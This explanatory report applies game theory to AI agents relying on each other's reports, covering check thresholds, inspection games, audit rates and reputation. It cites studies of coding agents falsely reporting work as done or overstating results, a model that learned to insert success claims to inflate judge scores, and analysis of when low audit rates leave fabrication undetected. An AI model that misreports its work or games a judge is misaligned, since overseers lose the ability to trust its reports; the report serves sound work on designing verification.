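# How AI agents decide how far to rely on one another's reports, and what repeated interaction changes

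## What it means for one AI agent to rely on another's report

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and observe the result. Companies run these agents in teams, with one agent dividing up a job and others doing the pieces, and some have begun to let their agents deal with those of customers and suppliers. In these settings, an agent gets much of its information from other agents. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone relies on the testimony of experts, and they ask on what basis anyone should trust AI in the same way. This report examines on what basis one AI agent does, or should, rely on what another tells it, and what changes once the two interact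 repeatedly.

Suppose a coordinating agent asks a coding agent to repair part of a program, and the coding agent replies, "The tests pass." The coordinator can accept the report and merge the code, rerun the tests itself, or ignore the report and leave the code out.

A similar message appears in real work logs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done." But it had pushed its work to the wrong copy of the repository, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) stayed as it was. The user questioned the report only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The recipient was a person, but a coordinating agent would have faced the same three options.

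### Terms

A *report* is any statement one agent makes to another about the world, its own work or a third agent. The *sender* makes the report and the *receiver* decides what to do with it. *Reliance* means acting on a report without checking it. It can be full, partial (a coordinator merges another agent's code but keeps the old version ready) or conditional on the sender's track record. Reliance is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with how often the sender is right. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, use a stricter standard, under which an agent relies well if its choices minimize the expected cost of the whole interaction. By that standard, the receiver may still need to check a reliable sender's report when a mistake would do serious damage.

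A *check* is a step that uses resources and lets the receiver find out whether a report is true. Rerunning the tests is a check, and it takes time and computing. An *audit* is a check that an outside rule requires with a stated probability, often with a penalty for a false report.

Audit rates, penalties and duties to attach evidence are all *governance constraints*, meaning rules on the exchange that no single agent can change. Who can set such rules depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can impose an audit rate on its own agents, but there may be nobody who can impose one on the open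 internet.

If the coding agent sends the test log with its message, it has made an *evidence-backed report*, because the coordinator can check the claim against the log. If it sends only the message, it has made an *unsupported assertion*, even if the tests did pass. Economists use *cheap talk* only for messages that take no effort or expense to send, bind no one and cannot be checked. A bare "the tests pass" is not cheap talk in this sense, because the coordinator can rerun the tests.

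### Reliance and stated trust

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either an attitude or the act of depending on someone. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, distinguishes the two. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a behavioural choice.

Rating an adviser as reliable and following its advice often go together, but not always. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's ratings of their advisers mostly tracked how far they followed them. Yet participants who had feedback on an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale and still took its advice on 61% of the final trials.

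Language models show a larger gap between stated trust and behaviour. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) and tried to build trust between them through friendly conversation, prewritten dialogue or instructions. They measured trust with an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships, with investment games, and with a test of how easily one copy could talk the other out of an answer. Across the different ways of building trust, the questionnaire scores had little correlation with the behavioural measures, or a strongly negative one. The researchers suspect that the stated trust was largely flattery. These models are now old, and being easy to persuade is only a rough stand-in for reliance, so the pattern may not carry over to current systems.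 The results are still a good reason not to treat a model's stated opinion of its partner as a measure of what it will do.

An agent can also judge another agent accurately without acting on that judgment. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. The agents scored one another after each game, and within a few games the scores identified the saboteur. Agreement rates rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores.

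In the rest of this report, "reliance" always refers to an agent's behaviour. Some researchers call this behaviour "trust". For example, *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how rarely an agent pays to check a teammate, which this report calls reliance.

### The accept, check or ignore rule

Suppose the report is true with probability *p*. The receiver gains *b* by acting on a true report and loses *l* by acting on a false one. Checking the report reduces the receiver's payoff by *k* and, for now, always reveals whether the report is true. A receiver that checks acts only if the report is true.

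| Choice | If the report is true | If the report is false | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | *b* | −*l* | *pb* − (1−*p*)*l* |
| Check | *b* − *k* | −*k* | *pb* − *k* |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The receiver does better to check a report than to ignore it when *pb* is greater than *k*, that is, when *p* is above *k*/*b*. It does better to rely on the report without checking when the expected loss from a false report, (1−*p*)*l*, is smaller than the resources the check uses, *k*, that is, when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*l*. With *b* = 10, *l* = 30 and *k* = 2, the receiver should ignore the report when *p* is below 0.2, check it when *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.933, and rely on it when *p* is higher.

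The middle band, where the receiver should check the report, is wide because checking reduces the receiver's payoff only slightly here. Without a check, the receiver would break even on acting at *p* = 0.75. A check is also most useful at that point, where it adds 7.5 to the expected payoff before the reduction for checking. If that reduction were more than 7.5, the middle band would disappear, and the receiver should either rely on the report or ignore it.

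Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two such cut-offs for doctors deciding whether to withhold a treatment, order a test or treat immediately.

The upper cut-off depends on the loss, so the right way to handle a report can change with what the receiver is about to do with it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days earlier, in effect a report from the agent's own past. The agent should send routine printed documents without checking the address, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. If the address has a 0.72 probability of being right, and *b* and *k* are as above, a loss of 5 gives an upper cut-off of 0.6, so the agent relies on the address. A loss of 30 raises the cut-off to 0.933, so the agent checks.

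A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the receiver does, but agents buy checks that aren't worth the price. In one of Chu and Huang's simulated tasks, a trial of a junior colleague's work cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by 0.046, yet six of the seven models tested bought it. In a set of scenarios where skipping the test was always the best choice, the models bought 108 tests in total, and 61 of those would have been useless even if free.

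Under this rule, a slight improvement in the sender can also end checking entirely. The receiver checks every report at *p* = 0.93 and none at 0.94. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives the same kind of abrupt change for a worker who hands tasks to an AI system. Small changes in ability can switch the best policy between not delegating, delegating with verification and delegating without it.

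Real checks make mistakes, and this changes the rule when the stakes are high. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a coding agent's report with the log of what the agent did. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and cleared about 98% of the faithful ones. Suppose using a check this good reduces the receiver's payoff by 2, and the claim has a 0.8 probability of being true and would gain the receiver 10 if it is. The receiver should rely on the claim if the possible loss is below about 12, check it if the loss is between there and about 224, and ignore it if the loss is higher. About one in thirty cleared claims would still be false, so when the possible loss is large enough, even a cleared claim is not worth relying on. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove in general that with an imperfect check, there is always a level of consequence past which an agent should decline without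 checking. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* works out the doctor's two cut-offs for imperfect tests in a similar way.

### What the probability refers to

In practice, the hard part is estimating *p*, because it must be the probability that the claim the receiver is about to act on is true, and that claim often goes beyond what the sender literally said. For example, a coding agent's report that "the tests pass" may be true of the tests it wrote for itself while the program is still broken.

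In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the two can be. They had ten coding agents build software features in stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. When an agent's own final tests passed, its work passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7% of the time. The rate over all stages was 50.4%, so passing its own tests was almost no evidence that an agent's work was correct. After a failed stage, work that passed the agent's own tests passed the hidden tests 24.5% of the time. With the payoffs used above, a coordinator should check in both situations, though in the second, checking would be only slightly better than not checking.

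Estimates of how often agents misreport also depend heavily on what counts as a false report. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. A report can contain many claims, so the chance that any single claim is false should be lower. They also classified claims from cases in which an agent had admitted an error, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Cruder misreporting looks much less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers fourteen agent set-ups given small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut. In twelve runs, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. A coordinator that looks only for invented work would therefore miss most misreporting.

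### From a decision to a game

So far *p* has been a fixed property of the sender, but senders respond to how receivers treat them. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an economic model of handing work to language models, notes that an agent that expects little verification may deviate from its contract.

If the coordinator reruns every test, the coding agent gains nothing by falsely claiming that tests passed. But once all the agent's claims are true, the coordinator does better to stop rerunning tests, and then the agent can gain from false claims again. The formula has no single *p* to use, because *p* depends on the checking policy that the formula is supposed to choose. Audits with penalties are one way to resolve this circularity.

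Training can lead an agent to send misleading reports even if it isn't scheming. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy did not. Training with a judge that accepts unsupported assertions will tend to produce agents that make them.

Game theory is the standard tool for analyzing choices that depend on each other. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Suppose a coding agent writes "the tests pass" on all its work, and less than a fifth of the work is good. A coordinator with the payoffs above does best to ignore every message, so the coding agent gains nothing by reporting more carefully.

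In a *repeated game*, the same agents face the same choice repeatedly, and each can base its current move on what happened before. How much that matters depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts relative to this one. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now, the same payoff one round later is worth 8.1, and 10 in every future round is worth 90 in total. At 0.5, that total is only 10. If a false report would gain the sender an extra 30 today but end all later dealings, the sender should report truthfully at 0.9 and falsely at 0.5. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the two agents meet again.

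Language models also retain nothing from earlier sessions unless someone puts the history into their input, as Buyl and colleagues mention. Without that history, each interaction between two agents is a separate one-round game, however many times they have met.

### Four kinds of evidence

Theory shows what follows from stated payoffs and information. The proof by Wang, Wang and colleagues holds wherever its assumptions do, but it cannot show whether any actual agent estimates *p* sensibly. Simulations show which strategies spread when many simple programmed agents interact. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) and *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) simulate strategies that monitor a partner less once it has cooperated for long enough, and the results depend on which strategies and costs the researchers included. Experiments place real language models in a controlled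 exchange and vary one thing at a time. Chen, for example, scripted one teammate's failures and counted the checks that the other agents paid for. This method can establish cause and effect for those models in that game, but a scripted teammate cannot change its behaviour in response to the checks. Observation shows what agents report in actual work and how often they are wrong, but it gives weak evidence about causes, and sometimes the truth cannot be determined. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims and had to leave 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work.

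## Theory of a single exchange, with checks and penalties

When two agents deal only once, the receiver has no track record for the sender, who in turn has no future business to protect. The receiver can judge the report only from what the sender stands to gain and whatever a check would reveal. In the simplest case, no check is possible.

### Messages that nobody can check

Suppose a coordinating agent hands a job to a second agent and asks what share of a computing budget the job needs. Only the second agent knows, and its answer is cheap talk, since the coordinator will never find out whether it was honest. The second agent would like somewhat more than the job needs, as a safety margin, though it isn't hostile.

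Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey. In the standard example of their model, the true need *m* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The coordinator grants an amount *y* and loses (*y* − *m*)². The sender loses (*y* − *m* − 0.1)², so it always wants a grant 0.1 above the true need, and this 0.1 is called its bias.

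The sender cannot convey the exact number. If the coordinator believed every figure, the sender would add 0.1 to each. A coordinator that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the sender would then add 0.2.

A coarser message can work. Let the sender say only "small" or "large", with the line between them at *a*. After "small", the coordinator does best to grant the middle of the lower interval, *a*/2. After "large", it grants (1 + *a*)/2. A sender whose need is exactly *a* must be indifferent between the two messages, so the grant it would like, *a* + 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

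*a* + 0.1 = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = ¼ + *a*/2

This gives *a* = 0.3. The coordinator grants 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". A sender that needs 0.25 wants 0.35. The small grant is 0.20 too low and the large one is 0.30 too high, so it truthfully says "small".

With a bias of *d* instead of 0.1, the boundary between the two intervals is ½ − 2*d*. The lower interval shrinks as the bias grows, and at a bias of 0.25 or more it disappears and the message conveys nothing. A smaller bias allows more intervals and so more precise messages. Three intervals need a bias below about 0.083, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so claims of a small need are more precise. This is to be expected, because a sender that wants a larger budget has little reason to understate its need.

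The coordinator's average loss is 0.083 with no messages and 0.031 with the two messages. The sender's average loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041. But if the sender could commit to reporting the exact truth, its loss would be only 0.010. Its lack of credibility therefore increases its own loss, which gives it a reason to look for proof.

Crawford and Sobel show that equilibrium messages take this interval form under fairly general assumptions. Under stronger assumptions, they show that both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct one, so the theorem stands. Two agents may still fail to reach the informative equilibrium, because there is always another in which the coordinator ignores every message.

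### Evidence that a sender can withhold but not forge

The result is much more favourable when the sender has a test log that it can show or withhold but cannot alter, because the receiver can learn from the sender's choice to withhold it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this case to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

Suppose the log shows a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The receiver values the work at the score it expects, and the sender always wants a higher valuation. If every sender kept quiet, the receiver would value each one's work at the average, 0.5. Any sender with a score above 0.5 would then gain by showing its log. Only senders with scores below 0.5 would stay silent, so the receiver would lower its valuation of their work to 0.25. Senders with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by showing their logs too, and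 the valuation would fall to 0.125. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until every sender with a score above zero shows its log and the receiver treats silence as a score of zero.

The receiver's scepticism is enough to make senders disclose, even if no one requires it. This result depends on several assumptions, and small departures from them let many senders withhold information.

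Unravelling is complete only if the receiver knows that the sender has the evidence. Suppose that one sender in five has no log and cannot prove that it has none. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and unravelling stops at the score the receiver expects from a silent sender, which is about 0.31 in this example. Senders whose logs show lower scores stay silent, and they make up more than half of all silent senders.

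Showing the evidence must also require no resources. If it takes resources worth 0.1, a sender discloses only when its score is above 0.2, because below that it gains less than 0.1 over staying silent. The receiver must also know what the sender wants it to believe, or it can't tell what a silent sender would want to hide. Finally, the receiver must infer from silence that the score is low. If it naively values a silent sender's work at 0.5, it will never see a log with a score below 0.5.

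Finally, unravelling reveals only what the logs measure, so the logs have to measure something that helps answer the question. If they came from tests as uninformative as the agents' own tests in *FeatureArc*, a coordinator could receive every log, all of them genuine, and still know very little about the code.

### The inspection game

Many reports that AI agents send one another fall between these cases. The sender can make a false claim, and the receiver can expose it by spending resources on a check. The *inspection game* is the standard model of this situation.

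The sender either does the work and reports honestly, or skips it and fabricates a report. Compared with reporting honestly, fabricating gains the sender *V* if the receiver accepts the report and loses it *L* if the receiver catches the fabrication. The receiver's payoffs *b*, *l* and *k* are the same as in the accept, check or ignore rule, and we assume for now that checks never err. The sender and receiver choose at the same time.

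| | Receiver relies | Receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender is honest | sender 0, receiver *b* | sender 0, receiver *b* − *k* |
| Sender fabricates | sender *V*, receiver −*l* | sender −*L*, receiver −*k* |

The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each agent chooses at random between its two options, with probabilities that leave the other agent indifferent between its own two. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because if one agent always reports honestly, the other gains by not checking, and if the other never checks, the first gains by fabricating.

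Let *c* be the share of reports that the receiver checks. Fabricating earns the sender (1 − *c*)*V* − *cL* on average, and honesty earns 0. These are equal when

*c* = *V*/(*V* + *L*).

This is the *deterrence threshold*. The sender fabricates if it expects fewer checks than this and stays honest if it expects more.

Let *f* be the share of reports that the sender fabricates. A check always uses *k*, and it saves the receiver *l* in a fraction *f* of cases. The receiver is therefore indifferent when *fl* = *k*, or

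*f* = *k*/*l*.

With *k* = 2 and *l* = 30, the sender fabricates 6.7% of its reports and the other 93.3% are true. That 93.3% equals the upper cut-off from the rule for a single decision. In the game, the sender's incentives push *p* to that cut-off.

If *V* = 1 and *L* = 4, the receiver checks 20% of reports. Raising *L* to 9 halves the check rate to 10% but leaves the fabrication rate at 6.7%. In this *paradox of penalties*, a heavier penalty makes the sender more cautious at any given check rate, but the receiver then has less reason to check. It checks less often, until the sender is as tempted to fabricate as before.

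After the increase, the receiver catches fewer fabrications, so accepted fabrications rise from 5.3% to 6.0% of all reports. The receiver gains as much by checking less as it loses to the additional accepted fabrications, so its total payoff doesn't change. Changing the receiver's parameters, by contrast, can reduce fabrication. Either halving *k* to 1 or doubling *l* halves the fabrication rate to 3.3%.

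### How robust the paradox is

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, stated the paradox for police and speeding drivers. In the model, higher fines lower the rate of enforcement but don't reduce speeding, because police respond to what drivers do. Analysts who treat the chance of meeting a patrol as fixed, like the chance of rain, wrongly conclude that higher fines mean less speeding. Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect as fines for bad behaviour. Tsebelis also applied this to organisations, where managers who can set the penalties would make them harsh so that they could monitor less, even though their subordinates would behave no better.

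His empirical support was indirect. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This finding fits the paradox, but it also fits a deterrent effect that the studies were too crude to detect.

Tsebelis held that the result survives when the players move in sequence, when they are unsure of each other's payoffs, and when they gradually shift towards whatever has given them higher payoffs. But Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. Even when the players move simultaneously, it holds only if they choose among separate options (speed or don't speed) rather than along a continuous scale, and only if the change in payoffs is small.

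The two sides disagree about moving first because they mean different things by "first". In Tsebelis's sequential version, police who choose a high patrol rate will want to cut it as soon as drivers slow down, so only the original equilibrium lasts. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's police announce a rate and keep to it even when it no longer looks worthwhile. Both arguments are valid, and which one applies depends on whether the inspector can commit to a patrol rate.

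*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing small changes in fines from large ones. It models a person who chooses among several degrees of non-compliance and an inspector that cannot commit. Small changes do not affect the odds of each violation, as Tsebelis predicted, but large ones can change which violations the person considers.

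The same thing can happen with agents' reports. Suppose the sender above can also exaggerate. Exaggerating gains it 0.5 if the receiver accepts the report and loses it 4 if the receiver catches it, and catching it saves the receiver 10. Checking 11% of reports is enough to deter exaggeration, so nobody exaggerates while the receiver checks 20% because of fabrication. If the penalty for fabrication rises from 4 to 9, checking 10% is enough to deter fabrication but not exaggeration. In the new equilibrium, the receiver checks 11% of reports, and the sender never fabricates but exaggerates in 20% of them. The receiver is no better off, but a designer who tracked only fabrication would consider the higher penalty a complete success.

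*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, their behavior never settles. Crime rises while inspections are rare, inspections increase, crime falls, and inspections become rare again. The average crime rate over a cycle equals the equilibrium rate and does not depend on the penalty. The penalty still affects the swings around that average, and when it is very heavy, nearly every citizen offends at the peak.

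In finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours in each group. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely more than the gain from crime. It died out least often under moderate penalties. Penalties therefore do affect crime in this model, but the effect depends on narrow assumptions. A large penalty makes inspectors change their behaviour more slowly, so crime can die out before they give up inspecting. Citizens also can't reinvent crime once there is nobody left to copy. A language model can fabricate a report without having seen another agent do it, so the extinction result probably doesn't carry over to AI agents.

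Their result for the case where inspectors are extremely rare seems more relevant. The penalty then stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is rare, inspectors find too little to justify their effort and copy colleagues who don't inspect. Once no one inspects, crime takes over completely. A team of agents that begins honest could lose its checks in the same way if the checkers learn only from what they catch.

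In an exchange with Tsebelis, Bianco objected that real inspectors and offenders meet more than once (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990, *Crime and Punishment*). In repeated dealings, losing a good reputation can serve as a penalty.

### Audit rates set in advance

The paradox arises only if the receiver can cut back its checks when they stop finding anything. Suppose instead that a rule fixes the audit rate at 21% of reports, with *V* = 1 and *L* = 4. The sender then loses 0.05 on average by fabricating a report, so it reports honestly every time. The rule still requires the audits, even though they find nothing.

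The table compares the two arrangements, with *b* = 10, *k* = 2 and *l* = 30 as before. The figures in the last three rows are averages per report.

| | *L* = 4, receiver decides | *L* = 9, receiver decides | *L* = 4, rate set at 21% | *L* = 9, rate set at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports fabricated | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Reports checked | 20% | 10% | 21% | 11% |
| Resources used on checks | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
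| Loss from accepted fabrications | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver's payoff | 7.33 | 7.33 | 9.58 | 9.78 |

At *L* = 4, the receiver checks almost as often when it decides for itself as it does under the binding rule. Its payoff is 2.25 higher under the rule because the checks are guaranteed to continue. A binding rule also gives a heavier penalty its usual benefit, which is that a lower audit rate is enough to deter fabrication.

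However, the sender fabricates every report it can if the audit rate is even slightly below *V*/(*V* + *L*), which can happen if the designer underestimates *V* or if *L* is smaller than intended. Audit errors raise this threshold. Suppose an audit catches 87% of fabrications and wrongly condemns 2% of honest reports, roughly the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' detector. The audit rate then has to exceed 23.4% at *L* = 4, so the 21% rule in the table would not deter fabrication.

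Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a more general version in which many agents claim payments according to a private type, such as an income bracket, and a principal commits to an audit rate for each possible claim. They judge each policy by its worst equilibrium for the principal, so an agent that is indifferent between lying and honesty lies. In one of their examples, an honest low claim pays 1 and a high claim pays 2, with a fine of 4 for a false high claim. If the principal audits a quarter of high claims, low-type agents are indifferent, so they lie and the principal's payoff is 0.25. At any rate slightly above a quarter, everyone is honest and the payoff rises to nearly 1.875. The principal would like the lowest rate above a quarter, but no such rate exists, so the researchers look for policies that are arbitrarily close to optimal.

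They prove that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit can never hurt the principal. This matches the inspection game when the auditor can commit. Their near-optimal policies set the audit rate for each claim by how much it pays relative to its fine, and never audit claims that pay too little to tempt anyone to lie. For a team of agents, this suggests auditing reports of "finished" more often than reports of "partly finished" if finished work earns more.

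A limited stock of audits weakens the guarantee. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with fewer inspections than periods, facing an inspectee that can count the inspections. With two periods, one inspection, and a fine equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If the inspector commits to this plan, the inspectee acts legally as long as an inspection remains. But if the inspection is used in the first period, the inspectee knows that the second is safe and commits the violation then. Deciding independently whether to audit each report, with no visible quota, avoids this problem.

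An enforcer that commits to a strategy also gives up the ability to react. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in the handbook survey *Inspection games*, treat announcing a binding strategy as a natural part of inspection. But Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, consider cases in which enforcement can also repair the harm, as when a check finds a bug in time to fix it. An enforcer that waits can then match its effort to the violations that have occurred, but it must weigh this benefit against the deterrence it loses by not committing.

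Das and colleagues find that, in their model, adjusting audit rates to the overall pattern of reports does no better than keeping them fixed. This result requires so many agents that no single report changes the pattern, and it also depends on an assumption about how payoffs respond to that pattern. A coordinator with three subordinate agents clearly does not meet the first condition.

### How large the penalty can be

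If a rule can fix the audit rate, a very large *L* makes it possible to keep the sender honest while auditing very few reports. With *V* = 1 and *L* = 999, auditing slightly more than one report in a thousand would be enough. Franckx attributes the recommendation to set *L* very high and audit rarely to Becker's 1968 analysis of crime.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows how this reasoning goes wrong in a contract between a user and an AI provider. The provider can secretly substitute a cheaper model. The user sees a rough signal of quality for free and can pay for a closer inspection.

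In their simplest example, the better model costs the provider 1 more to run and is worth 2 to the user, and an inspection costs 1 and reveals which model the provider used. A user that inspects every job pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, and keeps nothing. If the user instead inspects one job in ten and pays 10 each time the provider passes, the provider still earns an average of 1 per job for using the better model, and the user keeps an average of 0.9. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 per pass leaves the user 0.99. The user can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more for each pass, so the game has no equilibrium.

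Saig and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and propose two restrictions, either of which restores an equilibrium. The first is that the payment after an inspection can't exceed the payment without one. The second is that the user can't commit to an inspection probability, since the provider may have no way to enforce the promise. With either restriction, random inspection can still help the user and never hurts it. The difficulty of committing to a probability is a problem for fixed audit rates generally. A sender that sees only its own audits can't easily tell a 20% rate from a 10% one, so it needs some other reason to believe the announced rate, such as a random draw by software that neither side controls.

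It's also unclear what an AI agent can lose. Its operator may forfeit a payment, or training may lower its reward. If neither happens, *L* is zero and the threshold *V*/(*V* + *L*) is 1, so only checking every report would remove the gain from fabrication.

### Auditors with incentives of their own

The auditor may also be a language model whose behaviour depends on its own rewards. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a *solver* that answers a question and an *auditor* that decides whether to send the answer for closer review. "Incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent reasons about rewards.

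The solver gets some extra benefit from a persuasive wrong answer, and in equilibrium the audit rate equals that benefit divided by the gap between its rewards for good and bad verdicts. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, pays for each audit, and pays an additional charge when it audits a good answer. The equilibrium share of bad answers is

(audit cost + charge) / (catch reward + charge).

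With a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and no charge for auditing good answers, 10% of answers are bad. Adding a charge of 2 to discourage false alarms raises that to 25%. The formula does not include the solver's penalty, so the paradox of penalties applies here too.

The two agents also don't reliably settle into the equilibrium. Instead of trying to reach it, Agarwal and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps adjusting both agents' rewards based on the results, aiming to hold the pair near the state in which the solver is honest and audits are rare. That state can't be an equilibrium under fixed rewards, but the agents take time to learn, so the algorithm can change the rewards before they have fully adapted. Das and colleagues' agents respond fully and immediately to any policy, which may be why adapting the policy gains nothing in their model.

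Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, on programming tasks. The method reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best alternative methods, and by 32% compared with a fixed right-or-wrong reward on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems. Training the solver without an auditor mostly taught it to decline to answer. The results are encouraging for training, but a company that deploys finished models usually can't adjust their rewards from one task to the next.

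### Using a doubtful report to direct a check

A report from a sender with different interests can be valuable even without penalties, because the receiver can use it to decide what to check. Suppose a coordinator has a hundred candidate fixes for a bug. One works and is worth 10 points, and each check subtracts 2 points. Searching alone isn't worthwhile, since a random fix has a 1% chance of working. If another agent knows which fix works, the coordinator can ask it to nominate one, check only that one, and accept it only if it works. An agent that gains anything from having its nomination accepted will name the working fix, and the coordinator gains 8 points overall.

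In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) study this kind of problem when the agent may lie about what it has found and the principal doesn't know the agent's preferences. Searching without the agent can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible procedure, as in the example. Always checking the agent's nomination can also do arbitrarily badly, because it is better to pick an option unchecked when checks are very expensive.

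If asking the agent is free, however, the principal can work out in advance whether checking a single nomination or searching without the agent has the higher expected payoff. The better of these two procedures always achieves at least a third of the best possible procedure's expected payoff, and at least half if every option takes the same resources to check. This guarantee holds whatever the agent's preferences, but it assumes that the principal knows how valuable each option is likely to be and that its checks are accurate.

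## Theory of repeated dealings and reputation

When a sender and a receiver deal with each other repeatedly, a receiver who discovers a false report may disbelieve later ones. The sender then has something to lose by reporting falsely, even if nobody can fine it.

### When a track record keeps a sender honest

Suppose a coding agent reports to the same coordinator in every round. Being believed is worth *v* to the agent per round. Fabricating a report gives it an extra *g* immediately, but the coordinator later discovers the fabrication with probability *d*, perhaps because the program crashes. If that happens, the coordinator never believes the agent again, and the agent earns nothing more.

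With a discount factor of δ, credibility in all later rounds is worth δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ). The agent loses this amount with probability *d* if it fabricates, so it stays honest if

*g* ≤ δ*dv*/(1 − δ).

Equivalently, δ/(1 − δ) must be at least *g*/(*dv*). The left side is the combined weight of all future rounds when the current round has weight 1. The table shows what the condition requires when *g* = 3 and *v* = 1.

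| Chance of discovery, *d* | Weight the future must have | Lowest δ that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.857 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.968 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 0.993 |

An agent that plans to fabricate in every round until the coordinator catches it faces the same cut-offs.

Even a patient agent can therefore fabricate reports when detection is weak. An agent with δ = 0.95 gives the future a weight of 19. It reports honestly if the coordinator discovers half of all fabrications but fabricates if the coordinator discovers only one in ten, because the expected loss from each fabrication is then only a tenth of the future value at stake.

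If a false report can be discovered only by checking, the chance of discovery, *d*, falls as the sender's true reports accumulate, because the coordinator has less reason to keep checking. Committing to an audit rate prevents this, as it does in the inspection game. A sender caught in a false report loses credibility, and that loss takes the place of the penalty *L*, so audits can deter even a sender that nobody can fine.

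Permanent disbelief makes mistaken accusations very damaging. Suppose each report contains one claim and the coordinator checks every claim with a detector as accurate as Yang and colleagues', which wrongly flags about 2% of faithful claims. Within 35 reports, about half of honest agents would permanently lose their credibility. This risk also makes honesty less attractive. At δ = 0.9 and *v* = 1, the largest gain an agent would forgo to stay honest falls from 7.8 to 6.5. The coordinator could instead disbelieve a flagged agent for a limited period, but that would weaken the deterrent too.

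### Threats that neither side wants to carry out

Permanent disbelief also hurts the coordinator, which loses a source of information. The threat is still part of an equilibrium. Once the coordinator ignores every report, the agent gains nothing by reporting carefully, and as long as the agent reports carelessly, the coordinator is right to ignore it. But Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) point out in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that the two could agree to start again, since both would gain. If the agent expects this, the threat does less to deter careless reporting.

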